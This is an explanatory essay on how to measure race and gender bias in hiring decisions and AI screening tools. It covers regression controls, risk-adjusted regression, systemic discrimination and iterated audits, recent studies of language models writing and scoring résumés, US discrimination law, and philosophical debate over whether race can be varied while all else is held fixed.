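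The statistical significance of these interactions may also be overstated, because the researchers calculated margins of error by grouping scores by project description, which tends to understate uncertainty when there are only 16 groups. Random variation between runs probably does not explain the interactions, since only 2.48 percent of the pairs received different scores when the model rated them again. The study covers only one model, which is now old. The researchers also report that social characteristics counted for more when the model ranked candidates side by side.

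### Three gaps from the same biographies

An auditor can use the same regression with real applicants, but the controls then have to remove differences in content between the groups as well as reduce noise. The choice of controls can change the result.

The invented scoring rule from earlier gives 0.04 points per word and deducts 1 point for women. Men's biographies are 50 words longer on average. Suppose that 20 of those words describe relevant experience, which is the only qualification for the job, and the other 30 are self-promotion that gives no evidence of ability.

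| What the auditor controls for | What remains in the gap | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 (gender) + 0.8 (experience) + 1.2 (self-promotion) | 3.0 |
| Total length | 1 (gender) | 1.0 |
| Words about relevant experience | 1 (gender) + 1.2 (self-promotion) | 2.2 |

The 1-point gap is the direct effect of gender. The 2.2-point gap is the *total disparity at equal qualification*, the whole gap between equally qualified members of two groups, including the part due to differences in the content of their profiles. For the calculation, the auditor only has to choose which of the three figures to estimate, not decide which one should be called bias.

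The regression gives exactly 2.2 only if, among people of the same gender, self-promotion is unrelated to relevant experience. If more experienced people also promoted themselves more, the coefficient on experience would include some of the effect of self-promotion, and the estimated gap would be smaller.

Suppose the auditor wants the total disparity at equal qualification but has no measure of relevant experience. The estimate is then 3 points, which is 0.8 too high. This is *omitted-variable bias*, the error from leaving out a feature that affects the score and differs between the groups. Its size is

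effect of the feature × difference between the groups = 0.04 × 20 = 0.8

In a regression with other controls, only the difference that remains after accounting for them is relevant. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of loan officers who look at an applicant's payment history. If payment history differs by race but is missing from the researcher's data, the regression can suggest discrimination where there is none.

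Auditors of language models can obtain the complete text that the model read, whereas no one can record everything a loan officer noticed in a meeting. But the regression uses only a few numbers calculated from that text, and the model may respond to something they do not capture, such as whether a profile says "led" or "helped".

An auditor who wants the 2.2-point figure but controls for total length makes the opposite mistake and gets an estimate of 1 point, because the regression treats 30 words of self-promotion as qualifications. This is *included-variable bias*, which comes from controlling for a feature that differs between groups but does not measure qualification. The documentation for *rar*, a software package that addresses this problem, gives the example of a job applicant's height. If an employer simply preferred tall people, a regression that controlled for height could hide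 the harm to women.

Jung and colleagues illustrate the problem with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees, and the court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. Controlling for the diploma would have made the racial gap look smaller, even though the diploma requirement was the practice in dispute.

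Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, published with a later version of the paper, work through a simplified version of the case. Only employees with a diploma can get a promotion, and their probability of getting one rises with experience from 0 to 100 percent. Experience is the same on average in both groups, but having a diploma has a correlation ρ with being Black. With ρ = −0.4, for instance, 30 percent of Black employees and 70 percent of white employees have a diploma. Since the average probability among those with a diploma is 50 percent, the company promotes

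- 0.3 × 50 = 15 percent of Black employees;
- 0.7 × 50 = 35 percent of white employees.

Controlling for experience alone leaves a gap of 20 percentage points, or ρ/2. Controlling for the diploma as well reduces it to zero. That zero correctly shows that the company treated Black and white employees with the same diploma and experience alike, but it is a poor measure of whether the company's policy put equally capable Black employees at a disadvantage.

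Many features fall between relevant experience and height. A postcode can be a proxy for race, but it may also contain information relevant to the decision. The legal scholar Ian Ayres proposed including such features but capping their coefficients at a level the auditor can justify. In the biography example, 20 of every 50 extra words are relevant, so the justified coefficient is 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 points per word. Adjusting for 50 words at that rate removes 0.8 points and leaves the correct 2.2. These numbers are given in the example, but Jung and colleagues note that such caps are hard to determine and defend in practice.

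Even the right control can remove too little of the gap if the auditor measures it badly. Suppose a program counts the words about relevant experience, and random mistakes account for a quarter of the variation in its counts among people of the same gender. The regression then estimates an effect of 0.03 points per counted word instead of 0.04. The adjustment removes 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 points instead of 0.8, leaving a gap of 2.4 instead of 2.2.

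Measurement error is a bigger problem when it differs between the groups. If the program counted 10 words of self-promotion in every man's biography as experience, the apparent difference in experience would be 30 words instead of 20. The regression would then remove 1.2 points, leaving a gap of 1.8. Sentiment scores are also a weak control, because they measure tone so crudely that much of its effect may remain in β₁.

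### Estimating qualification first

Jung and colleagues developed risk-adjusted regression, which avoids choosing controls one by one. It uses every recorded feature, but only to the extent that the feature predicts a relevant outcome. They applied it to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011 to test whether officers frisked Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon.

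The researchers first estimated each person's risk, the probability that a frisk would find a weapon. They trained a statistical model on the frisks from 2008 and 2009, using details such as the time, the location, the suspected crime and the officer's stated reasons for the stop. They also included race, because leaving out a feature that helps predict risk could make the estimates less accurate for one group. They then applied the model to everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011, including people officers had not frisked.

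Next, they ran a regression of the decision to frisk on race and estimated risk alone:

log-odds of a frisk = effect of race + g(estimated risk)

The odds are the probability of a frisk divided by the probability of no frisk, and the log-odds are their logarithm. The function g describes how frisks become more frequent as risk rises. The researchers tried several forms of g and got similar results.

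The table shows the odds of a frisk relative to those for white people under different adjustments.

| What the regression controls for | Black people | Hispanic people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| All recorded features | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Officers frisked 57 percent of the Black people they stopped and 44 percent of the white people, which are odds of 1.33 and 0.79 and an odds ratio of 1.7. Controlling for all the features reduced the ratio to 1.2, partly because they included "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some racial groups but did little to predict a weapon.

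Controlling for risk raised the ratio instead. An estimated 2.7 percent of the white people stopped had a weapon, compared with 1.5 percent of the Black people and 1.7 percent of the Hispanic people. Based on risk alone, officers should have frisked white people more often.

The last step is to test whether an unrecorded factor could explain the result. For example, an officer may have noticed suspicious answers but not written them down. Jung and colleagues assumed a hidden yes-or-no factor that could as much as triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and allowed it to be more common in one group than another. Even in the worst case, Black and Hispanic people remained more likely to be frisked than white people of equal risk.

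They checked whether tripling was a severe enough assumption by creating artificial data in which they knew the true disparity. They then deleted 20 recorded circumstances of each stop and repeated the analysis, and the range of estimates still contained the true value. Their later version uses a simpler limit, ε, on the average error in the risk estimates:

(1/n) × Σ |true riskᵢ − estimated riskᵢ| ≤ ε

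If ε is 0.01, the estimates may be wrong by up to one percentage point on average. An algorithm finds the largest and smallest disparities that are compatible with this limit and with the share of frisked people in each group who had a weapon.

The method still gives an average, which can hide differences. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but the reverse was true for high-risk people. So which group appears to be treated worse overall depends on how much weight each risk level gets.

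### Why this is harder in hiring

To use risk-adjusted regression in a hiring audit, an auditor would replace the risk of carrying a weapon with the probability that a candidate would do the job well. The auditor would estimate that probability from everything in the application, then compare the model's scores for men and women with the same estimated probability. In the biography example, only relevant experience predicts performance, so this procedure would give the correct gap of 2.2 points.

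An employer learns how well someone does the job only after hiring them. New York officers frisked about half of the people they stopped, so the researchers had an outcome for a large and varied share of cases. An employer with more than 100 applicants per posting may observe the performance of only one in a hundred. *Inverse propensity weighting for evaluating employee assessments*, by Bakhos, Elíasdóttir and colleagues, who work on hiring at Amazon, describes this problem at the company. The usual corrections assume that assessment scores relate to performance in the same way for rejected applicants as for employees. If that is wrong, the corrected estimate can be too high or too low. This problem is especially serious for machine-learning models, which may fit the hired group too closely.

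The people an employer hires also differ from other applicants in ways the application may not show. Suppose a company hires candidates with little experience only if they impress in an interview. Those who get the job may perform well, and a model trained on them would give experience little weight. It would overestimate the qualifications of inexperienced applicants whom the company rejected. A sensitivity test can allow for such errors, but when outcomes exist for only a few people, the range of possible disparities may be too wide to be useful.

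An auditor might try to avoid estimating qualification by comparing the performance of the people who got the job. If the women perform better than the men, perhaps the employer held women to a higher standard. Gary Becker proposed this kind of outcome test, but it can falsely indicate bias even when the standard is the same. In an example from Jung and colleagues, white loan applicants have either a 95 or a 50 percent chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99 or a 50 percent chance. A bank that lends to everyone with at least a 90 percent chance applies the same standard to both groups. Its Black borrowers still repay more often, so an auditor using the test would wrongly conclude that the bank held them to a higher standard.

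Job performance is usually measured by a manager's rating, which is more subjective than whether a frisk finds a weapon. In the biography example, suppose managers reward self-promotion at work as much as relevant experience. Words of self-promotion would then predict good ratings as well as words about experience do, so the estimate of qualification would count all 50 extra words in men's biographies. Controlling for that estimate would be the same as controlling for total length, and the auditor would find a gap of 1 point instead of 2.2. Testing for unrecorded factors would not reveal the mistake, because the test assumes the managers' ratings are correct.

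## Whether holding content fixed removes bias or hides it

In the biography example, the same scores produced gaps of 3, 1 or 2.2 points depending on what the auditor controlled for, and an employer cannot use a statistical test to decide which gap matters. Some researchers defend the 1-point figure because it isolates how the model uses gender. Others object that it leaves out more than half of the disadvantage that equally qualified women face in the example.

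### The case for control

If only the name on a profile changes, differences in qualification can't explain a difference in the model's answers, as they could in a raw comparison of real applicants. Suppose 40 percent of the men who apply for an engineering job hold a required safety licence, but only 20 percent of the women do, and a model accepts exactly the people who hold it. The men's acceptance rate is then 20 percentage points higher. Nobody could close this gap at the screening stage without accepting unlicensed women or rejecting licensed men, so it would be unfair to blame the model for it. A name swap would correctly show no effect of gender.

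When profile content is held fixed, the auditor also needs neither a definition of qualification nor data on job performance, because two identical profiles are equally strong by any standard. This assumes that changing the name changes only the perceived race or gender, which some philosophers dispute.

Using identical profiles also lets researchers compare models. Gao and colleagues gave every model the same résumés, so differences between applicants can't explain why Claude 3 Haiku favoured women while GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear preference. They also found that models with a stronger preference for Black candidates tended to have a stronger preference for women, and they suspect that both preferences come from how developers train models to behave. This pattern would be hard to find in hiring records from fourteen employers, because each employer attracts different applicants.

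### The case against control

If an employer deletes all names before a model reads the résumés, a name-swap test will always find a gap of zero, because the model receives the same text twice. The gap would be zero even if the model rejected everyone who had taken a break to raise children. The diploma requirement in the *Griggs* case would also have passed a name-swap test.

Critics of tight control argue that a profile already contains the results of other people's decisions. A manager who turns down a Black applicant for a first job leaves him with less experience to list when he applies for a second. Candidates also describe themselves differently. In Exley and Kessler's experiment, women rated themselves lower than men with the same test score. A model that treats such self-descriptions as accurate will underrate women even if it does not use gender, and a name swap will not detect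 this because it holds the self-description fixed.

As defenders can point out, the model did not cause any of these differences, but a difference between profiles affects the score only if the model gives it weight. In the biography example, the men's extra words of self-promotion earned them a 1.2-point advantage only because the scoring rule counted self-promotion in their favor. A rule that did not count it would remove this part of the gap without using anyone's gender.

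Not all supporters of hiding demographic information consider it sufficient. Rozado, for example, recommends it but still regards monitoring outcomes by group as essential.

### Dividing the gap into two parts

In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) propose a way to measure what both sides care about. They treat a hiring decision as one of many decisions, each of which can change what later evaluators see. For example, a teacher's grade may affect whether a student gets an internship, which may then affect their first job.

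The researcher first chooses which decision to study and which earlier decisions to include. These choices determine the *reference qualification*, meaning the qualifications people have before the included decisions affect them. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) define three quantities in a late draft of their article. A(g, s) denotes the evaluator's decision about a person from group g with profile s.

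- Direct discrimination is A(w, s) − A(b, s), the difference in the decision between groups w and b for the same profile. It corresponds to the direct effect.
- Total discrimination is the difference in the average decision between members of the two groups who have the same reference qualification. It corresponds to the total disparity at equal qualification.
- Systemic discrimination is the part of the total that would remain if the evaluator judged both groups by the rule for one of them.

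Total discrimination is the average direct discrimination plus the systemic part. In a hypothetical example with invented scores, a language model writes one résumé for a man and one for a woman with the same career, and a second model scores each résumé twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's.

| | Labelled as a man's | Labelled as a woman's |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé written for the man | 80 | 78 |
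| Résumé written for the woman | 77 | 73 |

The man scores 80 with his own résumé and the woman scores 73 with hers, a gap of 7 points. Relabelling the man's résumé as a woman's lowers the score by 2 points, and switching to the résumé written for the woman lowers it by another 5. But relabelling the woman's résumé as a man's raises the score by 4 points, which leaves only 3 for the wording. The results differ because the second model penalises a woman's label more on the résumé written for the woman. Both calculations are valid, and Bohren and colleagues also give a version that averages them, which here attributes 3 points to the label and 4 to the wording. An auditor who swapped labels only on résumés written for men would report a gap of 2 points.

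The two parts can also have opposite signs. In a hypothetical example from Bohren and colleagues, a doctor uses a nurse's notes on a patient's history to decide whether to recommend cancer screening. Given identical notes, the doctor recommends screening slightly more often for Black patients. But among patients who tell the nurse the same things, white patients get slightly more recommendations, because nurses describe their histories in more serious terms. Among patients with the same cancer status, white patients get many more, because Black patients less often know their family's medical history. All three results are correct, but each holds something different equal between patients.

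The same could be true of current hiring models. Most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested slightly favour Black and female names on identical résumés. If real résumés understate the ability of Black and female candidates, this preference may offset some, all or more than all of that disadvantage, and swapping names alone cannot show which.

### The iterated audit

To measure the systemic part, Bohren and colleagues developed the *iterated audit*, which extends a correspondence study to more than one decision. With two decisions, it has four steps:

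1. Choose the final decision and an earlier one that may affect it, such as hiring for a second job and for a first.
2. Measure direct discrimination in both, using profiles that differ only in the group signal.
3. Measure how the earlier decision changes a candidate's profile, and how the final evaluator responds to that change.
4. Give each group the profiles it would have after the earlier decision, and compare the final outcomes.

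An ordinary audit lacks the third step. Slight discrimination in awarding internships could matter a great deal if employers hire only former interns, or not at all if they ignore internships.

The first field experiment studied racial discrimination at automotive companies, where Kline and colleagues had found the largest gaps in callbacks. Among applicants without work experience, the callback rate was 13 percentage points, or 90 percent, higher for those with distinctively white names than for those with distinctively Black names, which implies rates of about 27 and 14 percent. When the résumé listed one previous job at a similar company, the gap was 4 points. Experience raised the callback rate by 10 points, or 50 percent. These numbers come from the 2024 draft, so the published article may differ slightly.

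An audit in which every résumé listed a previous job would have found only the smaller gap. It would also have missed that discrimination in the first round makes it harder for Black applicants to get the experience that helps in the second.

How much harder it is for Black applicants to get a job depends on the number of local jobs. If half of the callbacks led to a job, an application would succeed about 14 percent of the time for white applicants and 7 percent for Black applicants. The chance of getting at least one job from n independent applications is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that each application succeeds.

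| Local openings | White applicants with experience | Black applicants with experience | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 7% | 7 |
| 8 | 70% | 44% | 26 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 97% | 3 |

The gap in experience is largest when the number of openings is moderate, because hardly anyone gets a job when there are very few and almost everyone does when there are very many. Bohren and colleagues likewise found less systemic discrimination in areas with few or many openings. They used scraped job advertisements to count the openings and a survey of hiring managers to estimate how often a callback leads to a job. They estimated that systemic discrimination, which an ordinary audit would have missed, made up about half of the total in the second round. That share may be smaller in other industries, since they chose one with unusually large racial gaps.

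The second experiment looked at recommendation letters for jobs in science and technology. Bohren and colleagues put men's and women's names on fictitious résumés and had a language model write a letter for each. They then gave real hiring managers three sets of applications:

- set A, with men's names and letters written for men;
- set B, with women's names and the same letters as in set A;
- set C, with women's names and letters written for women.

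The managers rated how likely they were to hire each candidate and suggested a wage. To encourage honest answers, the study used the method of Kessler and colleagues. The difference between sets A and B is the direct part of the gap, and the difference between B and C is the systemic part. Managers said they were substantially more likely to hire candidates in set A than those in set C, and they suggested wages 21 percent higher for set A. With the letters held fixed, the differences between men and women were no longer significant.

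Swapping the names on these applications would therefore have revealed little or no discrimination by the hiring managers. But the three sets leave one of the four cells in the earlier table empty, because nobody rated men with letters written for women. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether such letters would hurt men as much as they hurt women.

An earlier version of the paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), contains a different experiment that tests whether evaluators correct for past discrimination when they know about it. Hiring managers rated résumés for entry-level jobs from 1 to 10. Some résumés with Black names listed as much experience as those with white names, while others listed less, in line with the discrimination an earlier audit had measured in entry-level hiring. The Black candidates with less experience scored about 0.2 standard deviations below the white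 candidates, and nearly all of this gap came from the difference in experience. The managers knew how that difference had arisen. They may have failed to take this into account, as Bohren and colleagues suggest, or they may have thought that experience makes people better at the job regardless of why they got it.

### When models write the résumés and screen them

Language models can now both write a candidate's application and judge it. *Automating inequality?*, published online in *PNAS* on 16 November 2026, examined both stages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, and the researchers randomly assigned the candidate's gender in the prompt. The average was 60 résumés per model and occupation. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам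 в ИТ* on the Russian technology site SecurityLab, identifies the models as OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2.

The women's résumés more often emphasised friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the intended gender 81 percent of the time, close to the 83 percent that Leininger and colleagues found for GPT-4o-mini's German résumés.

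The models then scored the candidates. To separate the effect of the gender label from the effect of the wording, the researchers had the models rescore the same résumé with the label switched. Because the text is identical, any change in the score must come from the label or from random variation. When résumés written for women and for men carry the same label, the difference in their scores comes from the wording. Both the label and the wording affected the scores. The original prompts differed only in gender, so the difference in wording did not reflect a real difference between the candidates, and treating it as a qualification would be a mistake.

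Averaged over all occupations, the gap between women's and men's scores was close to zero. But women scored about 2.7 percent lower than men in occupations where they hold less than 10 percent of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80 percent. In a simulated first screening for the occupations with the fewest women, their chance of passing was 4.8 percentage points lower than men's.

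In a reaction published in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School argues that these opposite gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted each other, but they probably explain only part of the contradiction. When Rozado forced models to choose between two CVs, the pooled results favoured women in every occupation except carpenter, including other male-dominated ones. Rozado used older models and a different task, and either could account for the disagreement.

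The averaging problem is also separate from controlling for content, because an auditor can break down the results of a name swap by occupation. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) did this with more than 14,000 artificial CVs based on the Mexican labour market, switching only the name and stated gender. Women's CVs scored higher when relabelled as men's in traditionally male jobs such as truck driving, and men's CVs scored higher when relabelled as women's in nursing and primary teaching. Holding the rest of each CV fixed did not hide these gaps, but it would have hidden the effect of wording, which the *PNAS* study could measure only because it started before anyone had written the résumés.

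That effect may be smaller for real applicants. When the researchers gave the models detailed information about a candidate's education and experience, the résumés for women and men became more alike, although the bias in scoring remained. A model given little information has to generate much of the career itself, which leaves more room for stereotypes. The experiments also covered only English and the US labour market, and involved no real employers.

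When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, the models recommended 1.6 percent less pay for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 in occupations with especially large pay gaps. When names replaced the stated gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 recommended more. Instructing the models to be neutral changed little. Instructing them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent, far more than the gap the instruction was supposed to correct.

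### Four million real applications

Experiments of this kind cannot show who gets through a screening system that employers use. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The screening tool was not a language model and did not read résumés. Its maker, pymetrics, had applicants play 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, a classifier learned to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in pymetrics's database played. It recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

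Swapping names would have found nothing, because the classifier never received a name. Bommasani and colleagues instead compared how often it recommended members of each racial group, using the *four-fifths rule*. This US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline flags a hiring practice if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant.

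Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But the guideline applies to individual jobs, and combining them can hide large gaps. Suppose a tool recommends 70 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of white applicants for one job, and 40 and 60 percent for another. The second job has a ratio of 0.67 and fails. If each group has the same number of applicants for both jobs, the combined rates are 55 and 60 percent, a ratio of 0.92, which passes.

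The table shows the results for individual positions with enough data, after a correction for testing many positions at once.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that failed the rule for this group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |

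If the affected group had been recommended for these positions as often as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have passed. The gaps arose even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each classifier before using it. An earlier study, funded by pymetrics, inspected seven of the classifiers and confirmed that the company had constrained them in training to avoid such gaps. Results on real applicants can therefore differ from results on the data a developer uses to build and check a system.

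But a gap in recommendations doesn't show that the rejected applicants were equally qualified. Bommasani and colleagues say they did not measure whether the games predict job performance. They knew the race of only about 40 percent of applicants, and the groups who applied for a particular job may have differed in relevant ways. The classifier also learned to find people who resemble current employees. If earlier discrimination shaped that workforce, the classifier could reproduce it, but the data don't show whether this happened.

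In *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for Stanford HAI, the researchers go further and write that the tools "increase racial bias". The data do not support this, because the researchers did not compare the tool's screening with how the same employers would have screened these applicants without it.

Outcome data can also show how one person fared across several applications. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4 percent received no recommendation, which is more than Bommasani and colleagues would expect if the decisions were independent. They found no such excess in the data from Kline and colleagues, and suggest that reliance on a single vendor may cause the excess. However, Kline and colleagues invented their applicants and designed them to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even separate and fair evaluators would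 reject some of the same people repeatedly. Holding quality nearly constant removed a pattern that would probably exist in any real labour market, so the two datasets are hard to compare.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two kinds of employment discrimination that correspond roughly to the two measures. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* means using an apparently neutral practice that disproportionately excludes one group, unless the employer can show that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

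The direct effect is closest to disparate treatment. A name swap shows that a model responds to names, but a court will usually also consider whether the employer meant to discriminate. The court cannot tell from an average over thousands of invented candidates why an employer rejected a particular person.

The total disparity at equal qualification is closest to disparate impact, provided that "equally qualified" means equally productive in the job, as Bohren and colleagues point out. But applicants can begin a legal case by showing a large difference in selection rates, such as a failure of the four-fifths rule, without limiting the comparison to equally qualified people. The employer then has to justify the practice that caused the difference. The results for pymetrics could therefore support the first step of such a case, but they would not decide its outcome.

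The status of disparate impact has become less certain. In 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so applicants can still sue employers themselves. In a June 2026 paper, Bommasani and colleagues considered it unclear how the order would affect future employment discrimination policy.

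Local rules may require audits of outcomes even if federal agencies lose interest. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, based on selection rates for each group. Its guidance lets a vendor combine data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that the guidance does not address the difference between combined and job-by-job results. An auditor could follow the guidance and still miss gaps like those at pymetrics.

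An employer who tries to remove a disparate impact can create disparate treatment. Suppose women describe their work more modestly than equally able men, and this lowers their scores by 2 points on average. Adding 2 points to every woman's score would equalize the average scores of equally able women and men. Bohren and colleagues note that an evaluator can offset a biased signal in this way, but only by treating the groups differently. A name swap would then show a 2-point preference for women. Title VII also prohibits adjusting scores on employment tests by sex or race. Giving less weight to everyone's self-praise would avoid treating the groups differently, but it might discard some useful information.

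### Which differences count as qualification

The two sides can agree on every number in an audit and still disagree about who counts as equally qualified, and each definition of "equally qualified" leads to a different measurement of bias.

| People count as equally qualified if they have | The gap then includes | How an auditor can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The same profile | The response to the group signal | Name swap |
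| The same career before anyone describes it | Also differences in wording | Letting the writing vary, as in the *PNAS* study |
| The same ability to do the job | Also differences in schools, employers and other content that do not reflect ability | Comparing outcomes among people of equal measured performance |
| The same potential at the start of their careers | Also differences in ability that later discrimination caused | Following careers over time, or an iterated audit |

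Evidence could settle part of the disagreement. If self-promotion doesn't predict how well people work, there is no good reason for a model to reward it, and both defenders and critics of tight control can accept that. Bohren and colleagues call this kind of disadvantage *informational*, because equally productive people send different signals. Better data on job performance would help identify it, though managers' ratings may have the same bias.

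Other disadvantages are *technological*, in their terminology, meaning that earlier discrimination has changed what people can do. Suppose a man and a woman start out as equally able engineers, but their first employer trains only the man. Five years later, he is the better engineer. A model that prefers him treats the two fairly if they are compared by current ability, but the whole gap is discrimination if they are compared by their ability when they started. Performance data can confirm that the training made him better, but can't establish which comparison to use.

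The sides also differ on whether an audit should judge the model or the whole hiring process. A developer can change how a model responds to names and how much weight it gives to self-promotion, but has no control over who got an internship. An employer can change much more. In the recommendation letter experiment, an audit of the hiring managers alone would have found no significant bias, but the employer could have removed most of the gap by no longer asking for letters.

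## Whether race or gender can be changed while all else stays the same

People who agree on what makes two candidates equally qualified can still disagree about whether an audit has changed only their race. A name swap shows that a model responds to a name. Researchers often go further and call the result the effect of race on otherwise identical candidates, but some philosophers and legal scholars argue that two candidates cannot differ only in race.

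Suppose an auditor has a software engineer's résumé that can carry the name Greg or Jamal, and that may or may not list membership in an association of Black engineers. A model gives the four versions these invented scores:

| | No membership listed | Membership listed |
|---|---|---|
| Greg | 70 | 73 |
| Jamal | 71 | 72 |

Changing only the name from Greg to Jamal adds 1 point if the résumé doesn't list the membership and subtracts 1 point if it does. Few white engineers belong to such an association, so the auditor might prefer to change both details together, from Greg without the membership to Jamal with it, which adds 2 points. All three figures are correct, but it is unclear which, if any, is the effect of race.

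### Kohler-Hausmann's argument

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that none of them is the effect of race alone. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian, made up as a white man, gets a newspaper for free. Her argument has seven steps:

1. To measure the effect of race alone, a researcher would have to change a person's race and keep everything else about them the same.
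2. Races are not biological kinds. Slavery, segregation, immigration law and unequal access to housing and schools created the categories, and a skin colour or a name marks someone as Black only because of that history.
3. Race therefore consists of social positions and meanings, and these affect how people interpret a person's other features, including their credentials.
4. Two candidates of different races with the same credentials are not identical apart from race, because their credentials don't mean the same thing.
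5. If a researcher removed everything that goes with race, only the marker would remain. Without its social meaning, a skin colour is no more a race than freckles are.
6. There is therefore no effect of "race alone" to measure.
7. Calling a difference in treatment discriminatory also requires a moral judgement about which features should matter, given what race means in that society.

A high-school diploma illustrates steps 3 and 4. An employer who knows that a city neglected the schools in its Black neighbourhoods may think less of a Black applicant's diploma than of a white applicant's. The researcher could give both applicants a diploma from a mostly white school, but the employer might then make assumptions about how the Black applicant got in. Membership in the association of Black engineers has the same problem, since it is surprising for Greg but not for Jamal. An equivalent association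 for Greg is hard to find, as Castleman and colleagues' "European Men's Professional Association" showed.

For step 7, Kohler-Hausmann cites an expert report from the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions. The report estimated that a certain Asian American applicant with a 25 percent chance of admission would have had more than a 36 percent chance if Harvard had treated him as white, and more than a 95 percent chance if it had treated him as African American. People can accept these numbers and still disagree about whether the policy was wrong.

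She still thinks audits provide strong evidence of discrimination, because most people agree that applicants with the credentials in the study deserve the same treatment, whatever their race. People agree less in other cases. If a man and a woman apply for jobs in identical skirts and the man gets fewer offers, whether this is sex discrimination depends on whether employers should accept men in skirts.

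Step 6 is the most disputed. Swapping the name on a résumé has a definite result even if the name changes the meaning of everything else on it. If a model rates the same diploma lower for Jamal than for Greg, the measured gap includes that penalty. The argument therefore undermines only the description of the gap as the effect of race with all else equal, not the measurement itself.

### Changing only the perception of race

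A common reply is that an audit changes the decision-maker's belief about a candidate's race, not the race itself. The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin developed this idea in 2011. This approach avoids two difficulties. Nobody can change an adult's race for an experiment, and race may already have influenced most of a real person's résumé. If the cause is the employer's perception, the experiment starts when the employer sees the name, and by then the rest of the résumé already exists. In the example, the effect of perceived race would then be +1 without the membership and −1 with it.

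Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, respond that this only moves the problem into the decision-maker's mind. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where an anthropologist shows people a woman moving her lips and waving a small stick, either with or without a pointed hat and warts. The movements are the same, but some people see a witch casting a spell and others see a woman talking to herself. It would be misleading to say that they all perceived the same action and differed only in whether they perceived a witch.

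Researchers usually write the effect of perceived race as

average of Y(Black, x) − Y(white, x)

where Y is the decision and x is everything else in the file. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that x may not mean the same thing in both terms. Suppose a prosecutor reads that a Black suspect and a white suspect were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may expect to find the Black suspect there but not the white one. Giving the suspects the same location makes them more alike in one way and less alike in another.

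A distinctively Black name can make people think someone has a lower income. If that belief is part of perceiving race, an auditor who holds perceived income fixed removes some of the effect they want to measure. If it is separate, an auditor who doesn't hold perceived income fixed mixes its effect with that of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that researchers often choose controls according to which differences they consider fair, without saying so.

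The same objection applies when a gap favours the disadvantaged group. Suppose prosecutors charge white suspects more often than Black suspects who have the same number of earlier arrests. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hold that this is discrimination against white suspects only if prosecutors ought to treat suspects with equal numbers of arrests alike. Someone who believes the police arrest Black people too readily might disagree that they should.

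The slight preference for Black names that Gao and colleagues found in most later models raises a similar question, which the size of the gap can't settle. A defender could say that the same record was probably harder for a Black candidate to achieve. A critic could answer that the model has no information about this candidate's obstacles and is crediting him with the average experience of a group.

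What a decision-maker perceives is partly an empirical question that researchers can study in language models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 19 models annotated pairs of short biographical texts that differed only in the name, one suggesting a white person and the other a member of a minority. The annotations reflected racial stereotypes, which suggests that a name can change how a model interprets the rest of a text, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would expect.

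Models differ in what they associate with a name. *AgentFairBench* presented 30 names on their own to four models and asked what each name suggested. All four identified the intended race every time. One model rated 93 percent of the Black names as lower in social status, but the Qwen model did so for none of them. Only some models therefore seem to associate race with class, at least when asked. The test doesn't show whether a model uses these associations when it scores a résumé.

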